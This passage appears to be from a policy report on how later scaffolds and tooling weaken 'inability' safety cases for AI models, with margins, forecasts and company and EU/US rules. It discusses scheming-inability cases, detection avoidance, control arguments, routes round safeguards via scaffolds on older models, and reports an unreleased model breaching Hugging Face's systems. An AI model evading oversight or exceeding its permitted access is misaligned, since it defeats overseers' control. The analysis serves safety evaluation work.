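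A newer and more convincing version of the reply is that developers now train their models so heavily to work as agents that this training may already produce most of the improvement that scaffolds used to add. This is most plausible for tasks such as programming, where a computer can check the result. For messier tasks, testers could estimate cautiously by assuming that better elicitation would raise the model to the level it has reached on the tasks it was trained for.

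Sceptics answer that developers move quickly to the next model and spend little time exploring the last one. They also say that failing to think of an improvement today is weak evidence that nobody will find one within three years. The cautious estimate partly answers this objection, since it doesn't require anyone to predict the improvement. But the best models are now so good at programming that the estimate could put them above the threshold for many other tasks, and a developer who adopted it might have to abandon the inability claim.

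### Can testers look for the component skills instead?

Hubinger also replied that testers can look directly for the skills a better scaffold would exploit, such as a model's ability to correct its own mistakes. A scaffold can show a model the error message from a failed program, but this doesn't help if the model can't use the message to fix the program. Hubinger suggested setting a capability threshold for self-correction. If a model passed the threshold, its developer would deploy it only where the actual scaffolds could be tested in advance.

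Balesni and colleagues describe a more general method. Testers draw a diagram of the skills that an attack requires and how they depend on one another, then design tasks for each skill and combine the results. Suppose an attack requires the agent to find a flaw, write a program to exploit it and avoid detection. The attack can't be more likely to succeed than its least likely step. If the agent writes a working exploit only 2% of the time, the attack succeeds at most 2% of the time, unless a new scaffold improves that step or the attacker can retry.

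Testers can also find out why an agent failed. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, measures performance on a task without help, with correct answers to the earlier steps, and with false ones. The same method would suit a hacking test. If the agent can't write an exploit even when testers tell it exactly where the flaw is and how it works, a scaffold that only improves the search for flaws won't help. If it succeeds with that information, the failure came from an earlier step, and an attacker might only need a tool that finds flaws.

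This is a better reply than the one about small gains, because it gives a reason to expect the failure to continue. But the diagram has to include every route to serious harm, and Balesni and colleagues note that there is no agreed way to check this. Google DeepMind's scheming case, for example, assumed that severe harm requires great stealth. Besides the CrowdStrike failure, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* cites a 2012 accident at the trading firm Knight Capital. Without any stealth, a faulty software release sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

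A model may also learn the missing skill while it works. Barnett and Thiergart point out that models can learn from material in their context window, such as a manual or worked examples. A model that is partly competent at several component skills might improve at the others this way, and even one that narrowly fails every component test could become good enough. The reply is therefore much stronger when the model fails a component test badly.

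Tools can also supply the missing skill. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reuses DeepMind's inability argument as one branch of a safety case that relies mainly on control. One open defeater, which the paper rates as high, is that scaffolds, tools, memory and accumulated context might add stealth that the tested model lacked. The paper describes the case for removing the inability branch as strong.

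Today's agents routinely repair their own failed programs. A developer who followed Hubinger's 2023 suggestion would probably now have to deploy its best models only where it could test the scaffold.

### When does the inference hold?

A failed test can still show that a system cannot do something if the developer controls the scaffold, the model lacks a skill that no tool can supply, the safety margin is large, or the deployment window is short. Developers will often need more than one of these, because each can fail.

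Hubinger considered a fixed scaffold the most important part of the answer to Krueger. A developer can keep its most powerful model mostly in-house, or give it to a few partners whose scaffolds it can test. The maximum is then taken over only a handful of agents, all of which the testers can examine.

An ordinary user with only a chat window can get around a fixed scaffold by running the model's program on their own computer and pasting the error message back, which a scaffold does automatically. An agent that can write and run code can also make its own tools. Balesni and colleagues warn that highly autonomous systems could gain access to resources their deployers never meant to give them. The developer may also add a memory store or a new tool to its product's scaffold without repeating the tests.

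An argument that depends on a fixed scaffold is partly a control argument, because it relies on restrictions. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* gives examples of inability and control claims. One is that a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". Another is that the system could cause harm but is under restrictions, that nobody will modify it to get around them, and that nobody will steal its weights. A developer whose evidence comes from one scaffold needs similar claims about modification and theft.

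Sometimes a developer can show that a model lacks a skill without running a test, but a tool may still supply that skill. Balesni and colleagues observe that anyone who knows how GPT-2 works and what it was trained on can conclude that it cannot process sound. No prompt will change that. But a scaffold could run speech-recognition software on a recording and pass the transcript to GPT-2, which would get around the limitation for many purposes.

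The condition is most secure when any tool that could fill the gap would be just as dangerous without the model. Suppose an agent cannot find unknown flaws in well-defended software. An attacker who had a tool that could find and exploit them would hardly need the agent. But the condition could fail if the tool were another AI model that could find flaws but not exploit them. Each model might fail the test alone, while an agent that combined them might pass.

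A failed test can still show that a system cannot do something if the system failed by a large margin. Goemans and colleagues propose conservative capability thresholds partly to allow for incomplete elicitation. Balesni and colleagues would let testers estimate a model's highest possible score from its current one, using the history of improvements in elicitation. If the score is zero, they suggest dividing the tasks into smaller steps to see how close the model came.

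A margin based on earlier improvements fails if the next one is much larger. A developer who had expected gains of around ten points would not have been ready for the jump from 5% to 71% on the first attempt. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance, so testers have no obvious point at which to stop. Its approach is to match the effort a motivated attacker would make, so the margin also depends on a guess about that effort.

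A failed test is better evidence of inability when the deployment window is short, because people have less time to invent a better scaffold. In the example with three scaffolds, a safety case that expired after two months would have ended before Notebook appeared. Expiry helps only if the developer then retests the model and can withdraw it or add safeguards. A short window also doesn't protect against existing scaffolds that the testers overlooked.

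A regular testing schedule may not solve the problem either. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro assumes that if a model stays below an alert threshold, models developed before the next round of tests will stay below the critical level. That assumption is about new models, but someone could also build a better scaffold for the existing model between tests.

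Publishing a model's weights undermines most of these conditions. Anyone can choose the scaffold, fine-tune the model to add a missing skill and keep using it after the safety case expires. The developer has to rely mainly on a margin large enough to allow for fine-tuning and every later scaffold. Theft of the weights has much the same effect, except that the developer may not know it has happened.

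*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore argues that developers should do their elicitation testing before release if they will have no control afterwards. They should also publish the result as a lower bound and describe how they obtained it. Others could then see which scaffolds and budgets the developers tried, and test the ones they left out.

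## How large a safety margin would cover later tooling?

If testers begin with a good scaffold, a margin of about ten percentage points would cover most of the later improvements researchers have measured. Covering the largest improvements would require a margin of 40 or 50 points, which would rule out almost every useful system. Nobody can reliably predict how much a particular model will improve. Researchers have tried to do so by converting improvements into an equivalent amount of training and by projecting test scores directly.

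### Compute-equivalent gain

Enhancements are hard to compare because they raise scores on different tests. Ten extra points on a maths test may be a bigger or smaller achievement than ten on a general knowledge quiz. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase a model's training compute (the amount of calculation that goes into training) to get the same improvement without the enhancement. The calculation has four steps:

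1. Measure the score of a model that had training compute *C*, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score with the enhancement, at the same training compute.
3. Estimate the compute *C*′ that a model would need to reach the second score without the enhancement.
4. Divide *C*′ by *C*.

In one case, a model writes 100 solutions to a school maths problem, and a copy of the model, fine-tuned to recognise correct solutions, picks the best. A small version of GPT-3 with this checker solved more problems than the largest version did without it. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the largest version took 26 times as much compute to train as the small one, so the checker improved the small version's performance by more than a 26-fold increase in training compute would have.

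Where no such pair of models exists, they estimate the gain from a trend. On another maths test, about 200 times as much training compute raised the score from 52% to 72%. Training the checker on human marks for each step of a solution, rather than only on the final answer, raised the score by 8 points. If every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, that gain is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

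The paper sorts enhancements into five types. The table gives one example of each and shows how much compute any fine-tuning used, as a share of the original training compute.

| Type | Example | Gain | Fine-tuning cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Teaching a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Having the model reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
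| Scaffolding | An agent that searches through possible actions and reflects on its failures | Over 10 on programming | None | 80 times |
| Solution choice | The checker that picks from 100 answers | Over 26 on maths | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |

Most of the enhancements in the survey had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. The higher running costs matter much less to an attacker who needs one success than to a company with millions of users.

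Davidson and colleagues concluded that developers should treat the result of a dangerous-skills test as a lower bound on what a model can do and add a safety buffer. Developers would then introduce protective measures before the model tested at the skill level they consider dangerous. Davidson and colleagues thought a smaller buffer might be enough if the developer monitored how customers used the model and could block risky enhancements.

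The researchers ran no experiments of their own, and the papers they drew on may have used tests that suited each enhancement. A gain can also be very large because extra training does little for a particular skill. On one maths benchmark, the trend method produced a combined gain of 1.2 million for fine-tuning and majority voting, and the researchers acknowledge that some of these estimates look implausibly high.

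The measure works worst for agents, because a model without tools cannot browse the web no matter how much training it gets, so there is no *C*′ to estimate. Davidson and colleagues suggested comparing one agent design with another instead, but found little data for this in 2023.

### Measurements since 2023

These gains are now mostly of historical interest because they come from GPT-3-era models and their immediate successors, and developers have since made several of the enhancements part of normal training. Step-by-step prompting had a gain of more than 9 on many tests in the original experiments, but its gain had already dropped to about 1.5 on several tasks with later models.

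Developers then began training models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much compute to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on a set of difficult science questions. Across several tests and models, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that the gain is equivalent to around 10 times as much compute, within a range from 1 to 100 times. About 10% of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement.

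The estimate is rough because Epoch AI had to guess which models shared a base. It also combines the effects of the new training and the longer thinking that the training made useful, which seem to have contributed about equally in Claude models. A developer would normally retest a model after such a change, but the estimate suggests that single improvements as large as those of 2023 were still possible a year or more later.

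Most improvements are smaller. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on the advances that leading companies find. He says many help about as much as having 1.2 times the compute, some as much as having twice the compute, and a very few as much as having ten times the compute.

### Forecasting the combined gain

A safety margin has to cover everything people will add during the deployment window. In 2024, Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate this in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*. They were mainly concerned with models whose weights are public or stolen.

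They first adjusted the published gains, usually downwards, to suit an imaginary average task. To combine two gains, they then raised the smaller one to a power between 0 and 1 before multiplying, because two enhancements that do similar jobs are worth less together than the product of their gains. For example, they gave a web browser a gain of 8 and a store of searchable text a gain of 2. They thought the two overlapped heavily and chose a power of 0.2, which makes the combined gain 8 × 2^0.2, or about 9.

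They combined the five types in a similar way. If the gains are *C*₀ to *C*₄, from largest to smallest, and *M* is a constant, the total is

*C*₀ × *C*₁^*M* × *C*₂^(*M*²) × *C*₃^(*M*³) × *C*₄^(*M*⁴).

With *M* = 0.6, the total grew about tenfold each year. Other values of *M* that they considered defensible gave annual growth of 4-fold to 40-fold.

Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that much of this was guesswork. Their totals for October 2023 were 169 for data, 161 for solution choice, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools, which the formula turns into a combined gain of about 45,000. There is good reason to doubt this result, because they also argue that no set of enhancements could make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming, which would limit GPT-2's gain on that task to less than 10,000.

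Part of the trend also came from people using more compute to run their enhancements. Lifland and colleagues recommended that later work forecast test scores directly and run experiments that add different combinations of enhancements to the same model.

### Forecasting scores directly

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) projected scores, mainly on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They tested 17 models with a simple scaffold that had a command line, Python and a file editor, and called this low elicitation. For high elicitation, they included the best scores other teams had published. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with the simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one, a gap of 29 points.

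They first projected how highly people would rate the best models on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers. They then predicted future test scores from how those ratings had related to past scores. When they tried this method on older data, its typical error for the best models was about 10 points.

| SWE-bench Verified | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score, high elicitation | 87% in January 2026 | 80.9% in February 2026 |
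| Best score, low elicitation | 54% in January 2026 | 76.8% in February 2026 |
| High elicitation reaches 90% | March 2026 | By April 2026 |
| Low elicitation reaches 90% | January 2028 | By September 2026 |

The first result comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison reported the second, which was Claude Opus 4.5's score with mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that SWE-bench uses to compare models on equal terms. It is even simpler than the scaffold Pimpale and colleagues used. In April, Inside Job's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), an online tracker, listed Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9%. By September, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0% with mini-SWE-agent, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

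The high forecast was fairly good, but the low one was 23 points too low. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts did not account for reasoning models. They expected a gap of 33 points between simple and elaborate scaffolds, and it turned out to be about 4. The most likely explanation is that developers trained their models to do much of what the elaborate scaffolds had done. Results that Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)* collected in February 2026 fit this. Across three scaffolds, Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 77.8% and 79.0%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 68.4% and 76.0%.

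Faults in the benchmark make the comparison less certain. OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, so a system that had never seen the solutions would struggle to score much above 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models could recall some solutions from training, which probably explains part of the later scores. Recall helps a simple scaffold as much as an elaborate one, so the gap on new problems may be wider than 4 points.

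Pimpale and colleagues also forecast scores on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. For January 2026, they expected 55% with low elicitation and 66% with high elicitation, a gap of only 11 points. They thought the gap was small because few people had tried hard to raise Cybench scores. A gap this small offers little reassurance for a safety case, since it may widen once people try harder.

### A worked margin

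Suppose a developer sets the capability threshold at 50% on a set of 100 hacking tasks, and its agent scores 30%. The inability argument holds only if

measured score + expected gain + error < threshold.

The error term covers chance. With 100 independent tasks and a score of 30%, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or 4.6 points. Multiplying by 1.645 gives a one-sided 95% allowance of about 8 points. The expected gain could come from any of three published results:

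| Source of the gain | Gain | Score + gain + error | Verdict | Highest score that could pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's improved scaffold for GPT-4 | 8 | 46% | Below the threshold | Just under 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Starace's experiment | 28 | 66% | Above the threshold | Just under 14% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified | 29 | 67% | Above the threshold | Just under 13% |

With the same test result, the agent passes if the first gain is added and fails if either of the other two is. Even the cautious 14-point estimate of the second gain would bring the total to 52%.

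The example is only illustrative. The three gains come from different models and different tests, and none of the tests measures a dangerous skill in isolation. The last column also uses a fixed error of 8 points, although the error would be somewhat smaller at lower scores.

A developer could use a forecast instead, but the size of the margin would still depend on the test. On the maths test described earlier, each tenfold increase in compute raised the score by about 9 points. For HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, Davidson and colleagues used a figure of 15 points, based on only two models. If enhancements are equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute every year, a one-year margin would be 9 points using the maths figure and 15 using the HotpotQA figure. Adding these margins to the agent's score gives 47% and 53%, so the agent would pass with the first margin and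 fail with the second.

Broken tasks are another source of error besides chance. After giving up on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken. It also noted that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases. If 30 of the 100 hacking tasks were impossible to pass, an agent that solved 30 would have solved 43% of the rest. Adding 8 points for chance would bring its score to 51%, which is over the threshold before any allowance for better tooling.

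Adding points also assumes that a gain is the same size whatever the agent's starting score. In Starace's experiment, the rise from 56% to 84% multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about four. Multiplying the odds by the same factor would raise a score of 5% to only 18%, while adding 28 points would raise it to 33%. If enhancements usually multiply the odds, a fixed number of points is too strict for systems with very low scores. But nobody has shown that they usually do, and a scaffold that removes a single obstacle can raise a low score much further.

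### Why one number can mislead

Gains depend heavily on the model, but neither stronger nor weaker models consistently gain more. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues observed that larger models often benefited more from enhancements. In Starace's experiment, too, one of the most capable models gained the most. However, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *AI4AI at Test-Time* that the weaker of two models gained more.

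Qian and colleagues had stronger models write scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini. The test questions were about what people in short scenarios believed or wanted. The stronger models had access to 5% of the questions and revised their scaffolds over several rounds. With the best scaffold, GPT-5.4-mini's average score rose from 49% to 91%. In the worked example, only agents that score close to zero would satisfy a margin large enough to cover this 42-point gain.

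Much of this improvement came from ordinary code that took over parts of the reasoning. On one of the four tests, the scaffold could work out the answers from fixed rules, so it is debatable how much of the final score should be credited to GPT-5.4-mini. An attack is unlikely to reduce to such simple rules. But the experiment means that the right margin for an old model may depend on how well future models can write scaffolds for it. Someone with a stronger model would usually use that model directly. The danger is greater if its safeguards block an attack but not a request for an innocent-looking scaffold, which the person could then run on an older, unprotected model.

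Average gains are also a poor basis for a margin. Suppose ten groups improve a scaffold. Nine gain 5 points and the tenth gains 40. The average is 8.5 points, which the margin in the worked example would cover. But the tenth scaffold would take that agent to 70%, and if the group published its work, the others could copy it. Such an outlier becomes more likely as more people try, so a popular model needs a wider margin than an obscure one.

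The quality of the original test matters just as much. Suppose two teams test Claude 3.5 Sonnet against a 50% threshold, adding 8 points to its score for later gains and 8 for error. The team with the simple scaffold measures 33%, so the model passes with a total of 49%. The team with the best public scaffold measures 62%, so the model fails even before the margin is added. A fixed margin therefore rewards worse testing, unless the developer also has to show that the testers used a good scaffold. Weak test scaffolds are still a problem. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that models scored significantly higher in February 2026 after an upgrade to its scaffold, test environments and token limits.

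### What a wide margin costs

A developer that allows for a 28-point gain and 8 points of error would have to treat every system that scores 14% or more as if it might reach the 50% threshold. Many of those systems would never become dangerous, but the developer might still restrict access to them, add safeguards that sometimes block harmless work, or withhold them. This would hurt security teams, who use hacking skills to find and repair flaws. Since hacking relies on ordinary programming, a wide margin could also lead to restrictions on models that people mainly want for writing software.

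It is hard to predict how much earlier a safety margin would require restricting models. Pimpale and colleagues expected agents with simple scaffolds to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified almost two years after agents with the best ones. A margin wide enough to cover that gap would have meant restricting models nearly two years before the simple scaffold reached the threshold. The simple scaffold turned out to be at most about six months behind, so a margin covering the actual gap would have meant restricting models at most about six months early.

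A very wide margin can also make a test useless, because if nearly every new model fails, the result no longer helps distinguish safer models from more dangerous ones. Developers would have a strong incentive to raise the threshold or choose harder tasks, which could cancel the margin without anyone formally reducing it.

These drawbacks are smaller if a developer has good safeguards. If its model fails the test, the developer has to rely on those safeguards instead of claiming inability, and customers may notice little difference. The drawbacks are greatest for developers that want to publish a model's weights, who also need a wide margin most.

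### Should the buffer be fixed?

Several companies have written buffers into their policies, and a fixed number has advantages. A developer that commits to one before testing can't argue for a smaller one after seeing an awkward result. Outsiders can check the arithmetic without understanding the model. Unlike monitoring, a buffer works even when nobody notices that tooling has improved. A developer that leaves out the buffer because the evidence is poor is in effect forecasting no gain from later tooling, which is harder to defend than almost any other estimate.

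The main objection to a fixed margin is that no single number suits every case. A margin of eight points would have been too small for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple scaffold, and 29 points would have been far too large for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same benchmark about a year later. A fixed margin also doesn't vary with the length of the deployment window or how well the testers worked. It can create false confidence too, since a developer may stop looking for better scaffolds once the score plus the margin is below the threshold.

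A sensible compromise is to fix the method for setting the margin in advance and let its size vary. Testers could run last year's model on the same dangerous-skill tasks with last year's scaffolds and this year's, and measure how much the best score changes. This is close to the experiment that Lifland and colleagues called for. The developer would set the margin from the largest gain on any group of tasks, increase it for a longer deployment window and never let it fall below a fixed minimum. This method would still miss a sudden jump larger than any on record, but it would measure gains on the same kind of task as the threshold.

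## What do company frameworks and laws require when tooling changes?

AI companies generally promise to test new models with good scaffolds, but few rules require them to test again when somebody else builds a better one. Anthropic once set a fixed margin to allow for error and later improvement, but dropped it after about a year. OpenAI and the European Union both call for safety margins but let the company decide how large they should be.

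### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic's rules on tooling were most specific in September 2023 and became less specific with each major revision. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) set a threshold for models that could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy themselves. A model crossed the threshold if it met either condition immediately, or would do so after further work costing less than 1% of its total training cost. That work included scaffolds, tools, prompts and fine-tuning, so a model could cross the threshold before anyone had made those improvements. But the definition covered only techniques that Anthropic already knew about.

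Anthropic promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Effective compute is roughly the training compute a model would have needed without better training methods, so it resembles the compute-equivalent gain that Davidson and colleagues proposed. Anthropic aimed to design the tests to give a warning while a model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the dangerous level.

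That buffer was mainly for training. If a model was just below the warning level at one test and then grew fourfold before the next, only a factor of 6/4, or 1.5, would be left for better tools. A finished model just below the warning level would have had the full factor of six, enough for an enhancement with a gain of 5 but not for the gains above 20 that Davidson and colleagues estimated for some enhancements.

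The first policy also described how to test whether a model could act on its own. Each task would take a human expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it reached the warning level if it passed half the tasks. Testers could spend about $1,000 on each attempt, or more if they knew of improvements they had not yet built. Someone also had to read the records to work out why the model had failed, in case the scaffold was the cause.

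Anthropic also had a plan in case it discovered that it had underestimated a model already in use, as could happen if a better scaffold let the model pass tests it had earlier failed. The company would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. It expected that the buffer would usually make full withdrawal unnecessary.

### Why Anthropic dropped the buffer

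In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found several shortcomings, which it lists in its log of updates (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished its latest tests three days late because its teams were improving their elicitation. Some tests lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because it had no way to predict such a buffer with confidence. It judged that all these shortcomings posed minimal risk.

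Anthropic then extended the interval between tests to six months and removed both the 1% rule and the sixfold buffer. It said it did so because rushed tests were worse, specific methods go out of date, and nobody could yet say precisely how large a buffer should be. Measured gains from scaffolds range from almost nothing to more than 40 percentage points, which supports the last point. But this uncertainty is also a reason to choose a large buffer.

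The new version kept the idea of a margin. The May 2025 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Testers used versions of the model without safety training and considered how much a realistic attacker could gain from scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompts. They also informally forecast how far improvements in elicitation would raise scores before the next round of tests. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

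Anthropic's six-month rule for retesting applied to existing models as well as new ones, and the company named better agent scaffolds as one of the improvements the rule was meant to catch. Anthropic used a fixed interval because it had no good way to measure how much these improvements added to a model's capabilities. This was crude, but it meant the company would test again even if nobody had noticed a new scaffold.

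The wording still left out some important cases. "Widely accessible" meant that a moderately resourced group could use the technique without confidential information or a lot of custom infrastructure, so the policy did not require Anthropic to account for a government's secret scaffold. Anthropic also did not have to account for "surprising" advances. Palisade's scaffold raised GPT-4o's hacking score by 42 points with fairly ordinary techniques, and it is debatable whether such an advance should count as surprising.

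### Anthropic's 2026 revision

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its whole *Responsible Scaling Policy*. It said it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4 (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026) took effect on 8 July. Outside its log of past changes, it has no rules about scaffolds, elicitation or a margin for later improvement.

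Anthropic now promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all its publicly released models and some it uses only internally. The report must present the evidence about what the models can do, describe the safeguards, and explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk.

Between Risk Reports, Anthropic must publish a new analysis if it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It must do the same within 30 days of deciding that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. If a customer builds a much better scaffold for a Claude model released a year earlier, the policy does not explicitly require a new test. The next Risk Report would still have to cover the model, but Anthropic could rely on its old test results.

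The revision also dropped Anthropic's commitment to keep risk at an acceptable level whatever its competitors do, because the company thinks that pausing alone could leave the least careful developers in the lead. Anthropic sets out stricter standards as recommendations for the whole industry. Under one of these, a developer may at first rely heavily on "capability limitations" to argue that its models will not commit serious sabotage. The policy still includes inability arguments, but it no longer includes rules for testing them.

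Those arguments had already become harder to make. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out required more subjective judgement than it would like.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a Risk Report is good enough, then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Anthropic must get a full outside review only if the report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and the public version omits too much for outsiders to judge it. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to ask for a review. About once a year, another outside organisation checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

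Some external reviews go beyond these minimum requirements. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* cites METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports as the work closest to its own.

### OpenAI's frameworks

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) is more explicit about scaffolds. It tells testers to use the model's most capable settings, a variant of the model that hardly ever refuses, and the "best presently-available scaffolds". They should also match the access attackers will have, for example by fine-tuning the model if OpenAI plans to publish its weights.

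OpenAI treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people may achieve with the model. It promises to take this uncertainty into account, watch for better techniques and reassess its tests "as needed". But it does not say how many points to add to a score, or how much a public scaffold must improve before it repeats a test.

OpenAI's framework covers some software changes as well as new models. OpenAI has to apply it to any agent that substantially advances what AI can do, including one used only inside the company. The framework also applies when a major new feature or other change in how OpenAI offers an existing model makes the earlier safety report out of date. These rules would cover a powerful new agent built by OpenAI, but they don't clearly cover the same agent built by a customer, since OpenAI's deployment would be unchanged.

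OpenAI has updated its safety documentation for a new agent without waiting for a new model. In September 2026, it launched Dots, agents that run continuously and use the existing GPT-6 Astra model. On 29 September, it added an appendix about them to Astra's system card (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of senior staff, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. It also decides whether the framework applies in unclear cases. OpenAI's leaders make the decision on its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees them. The company promises to use outside testers if it thinks a release needs deeper testing and suitable testers are available.

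These rules may change, as OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had recently found that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold, and another of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The 2025 version gave little guidance for this situation. It required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until the company had specified suitable safeguards, and OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

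### Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Google DeepMind sets its alert thresholds below its critical capability levels. The gap is meant to be wide enough that a model below the alert threshold will not be followed by one above the critical level before the next regular tests. In its February 2025 framework, the company also said that testers would give models suitable scaffolds, so that the results would reflect the systems people were likely to build.

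The margin is meant for new models, so it may not cover scaffolds built later for an older model. A scaffold could also combine risks that the framework treats separately. *Lessons from External Review* points out that Google DeepMind has separate critical levels for misuse, automated research and misalignment, but none for misuse and misalignment together. Someone might use a scaffold to give a misaligned model the tools and access it needs to do harm.

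Microsoft's framework, also from February 2025, was unusually specific about elicitation. Testers were to connect a model to whatever tools would most improve its performance, try approaches such as several agents working together, and account for the resources of the attackers Microsoft was worried about.

### Europe's rules

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that these company policies served as a foundation for the EU's AI Act and for state laws in California and New York.

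The EU published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and is stricter about tooling than Anthropic's current policy. Companies that sign must use state-of-the-art elicitation, with scaffolds and tools that match the model's expected use and attackers' capabilities. They also need a safety margin that allows for improvements after the test, but the Code doesn't specify how large it should be.

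In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, OpenAI applies these rules by promising "appropriate safety margins". It gives one example, which is that it may treat a model as having reached a threshold if it cannot rule that out. This is a sensible way to handle doubt about a current test, but it doesn't show how much margin OpenAI would leave for scaffolds developed after the test.

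The Code also requires companies to update their safety reports if something seriously undermines the original conclusion. One of its examples is giving a model access to more tools. OpenAI's examples are further training, a serious incident, and changes in how people use the model or how OpenAI builds the model into its systems. A customer's scaffold could count as a change in use, but OpenAI does not mention scaffolds built by outsiders.

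Every six months, OpenAI also decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed. The first exemption is hard to apply when only the scaffold has improved, because OpenAI might need a new test to find out whether the model can now do more. The second can leave the old model without an updated report, even though people may keep using it after the new one is released.

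The Code requires independent outside evaluations in many cases. Companies send their reports to the EU's AI Office. METR (2025) wrote a document that follows the Code's safety chapter, with sections on evaluation standards, outside assessors and updates to reports.

The AI Act requires less of companies that modify somebody else's model. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, such a company generally takes on the duties of a model's developer only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. Writing a scaffold uses no training compute, so it would not normally give a company these duties, however much the scaffold improved the model.

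### American rules

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their methods for managing catastrophic risk, and a report whenever they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Developers must explain how they decide whether a change is substantial. The law doesn't define substantial modification in terms of scaffolds, specify how hard testers must try to elicit a model's capabilities, or set a safety margin. California's attorney general can seek penalties for violations, but the law doesn't require an outside audit.

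SB 53 applies only to models trained with very large amounts of compute, and the EU also uses training compute as its main test of which models need the strictest rules. A scaffold can therefore make a smaller model much more capable without bringing it under either set of rules. Even a gain as large as the one Qian and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4-mini would not change the model's training compute.

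Federal rules are harder to assess. In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary arrangement that would let the government examine leading models for up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release details of the arrangement. The public therefore cannot tell whether government testers must use strong scaffolds, or whether a new agent built on an old model would lead to another examination.

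The wording of state laws may matter more if Congress copies them. The day after the executive order, OpenAI published a proposal to write state rules, including SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, into federal law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology.

The table compares the rules with the clearest answers.

| Rules | Strong scaffolds in tests? | Margin for later tooling? | New test for a new scaffold? |
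|---|---|---|---|
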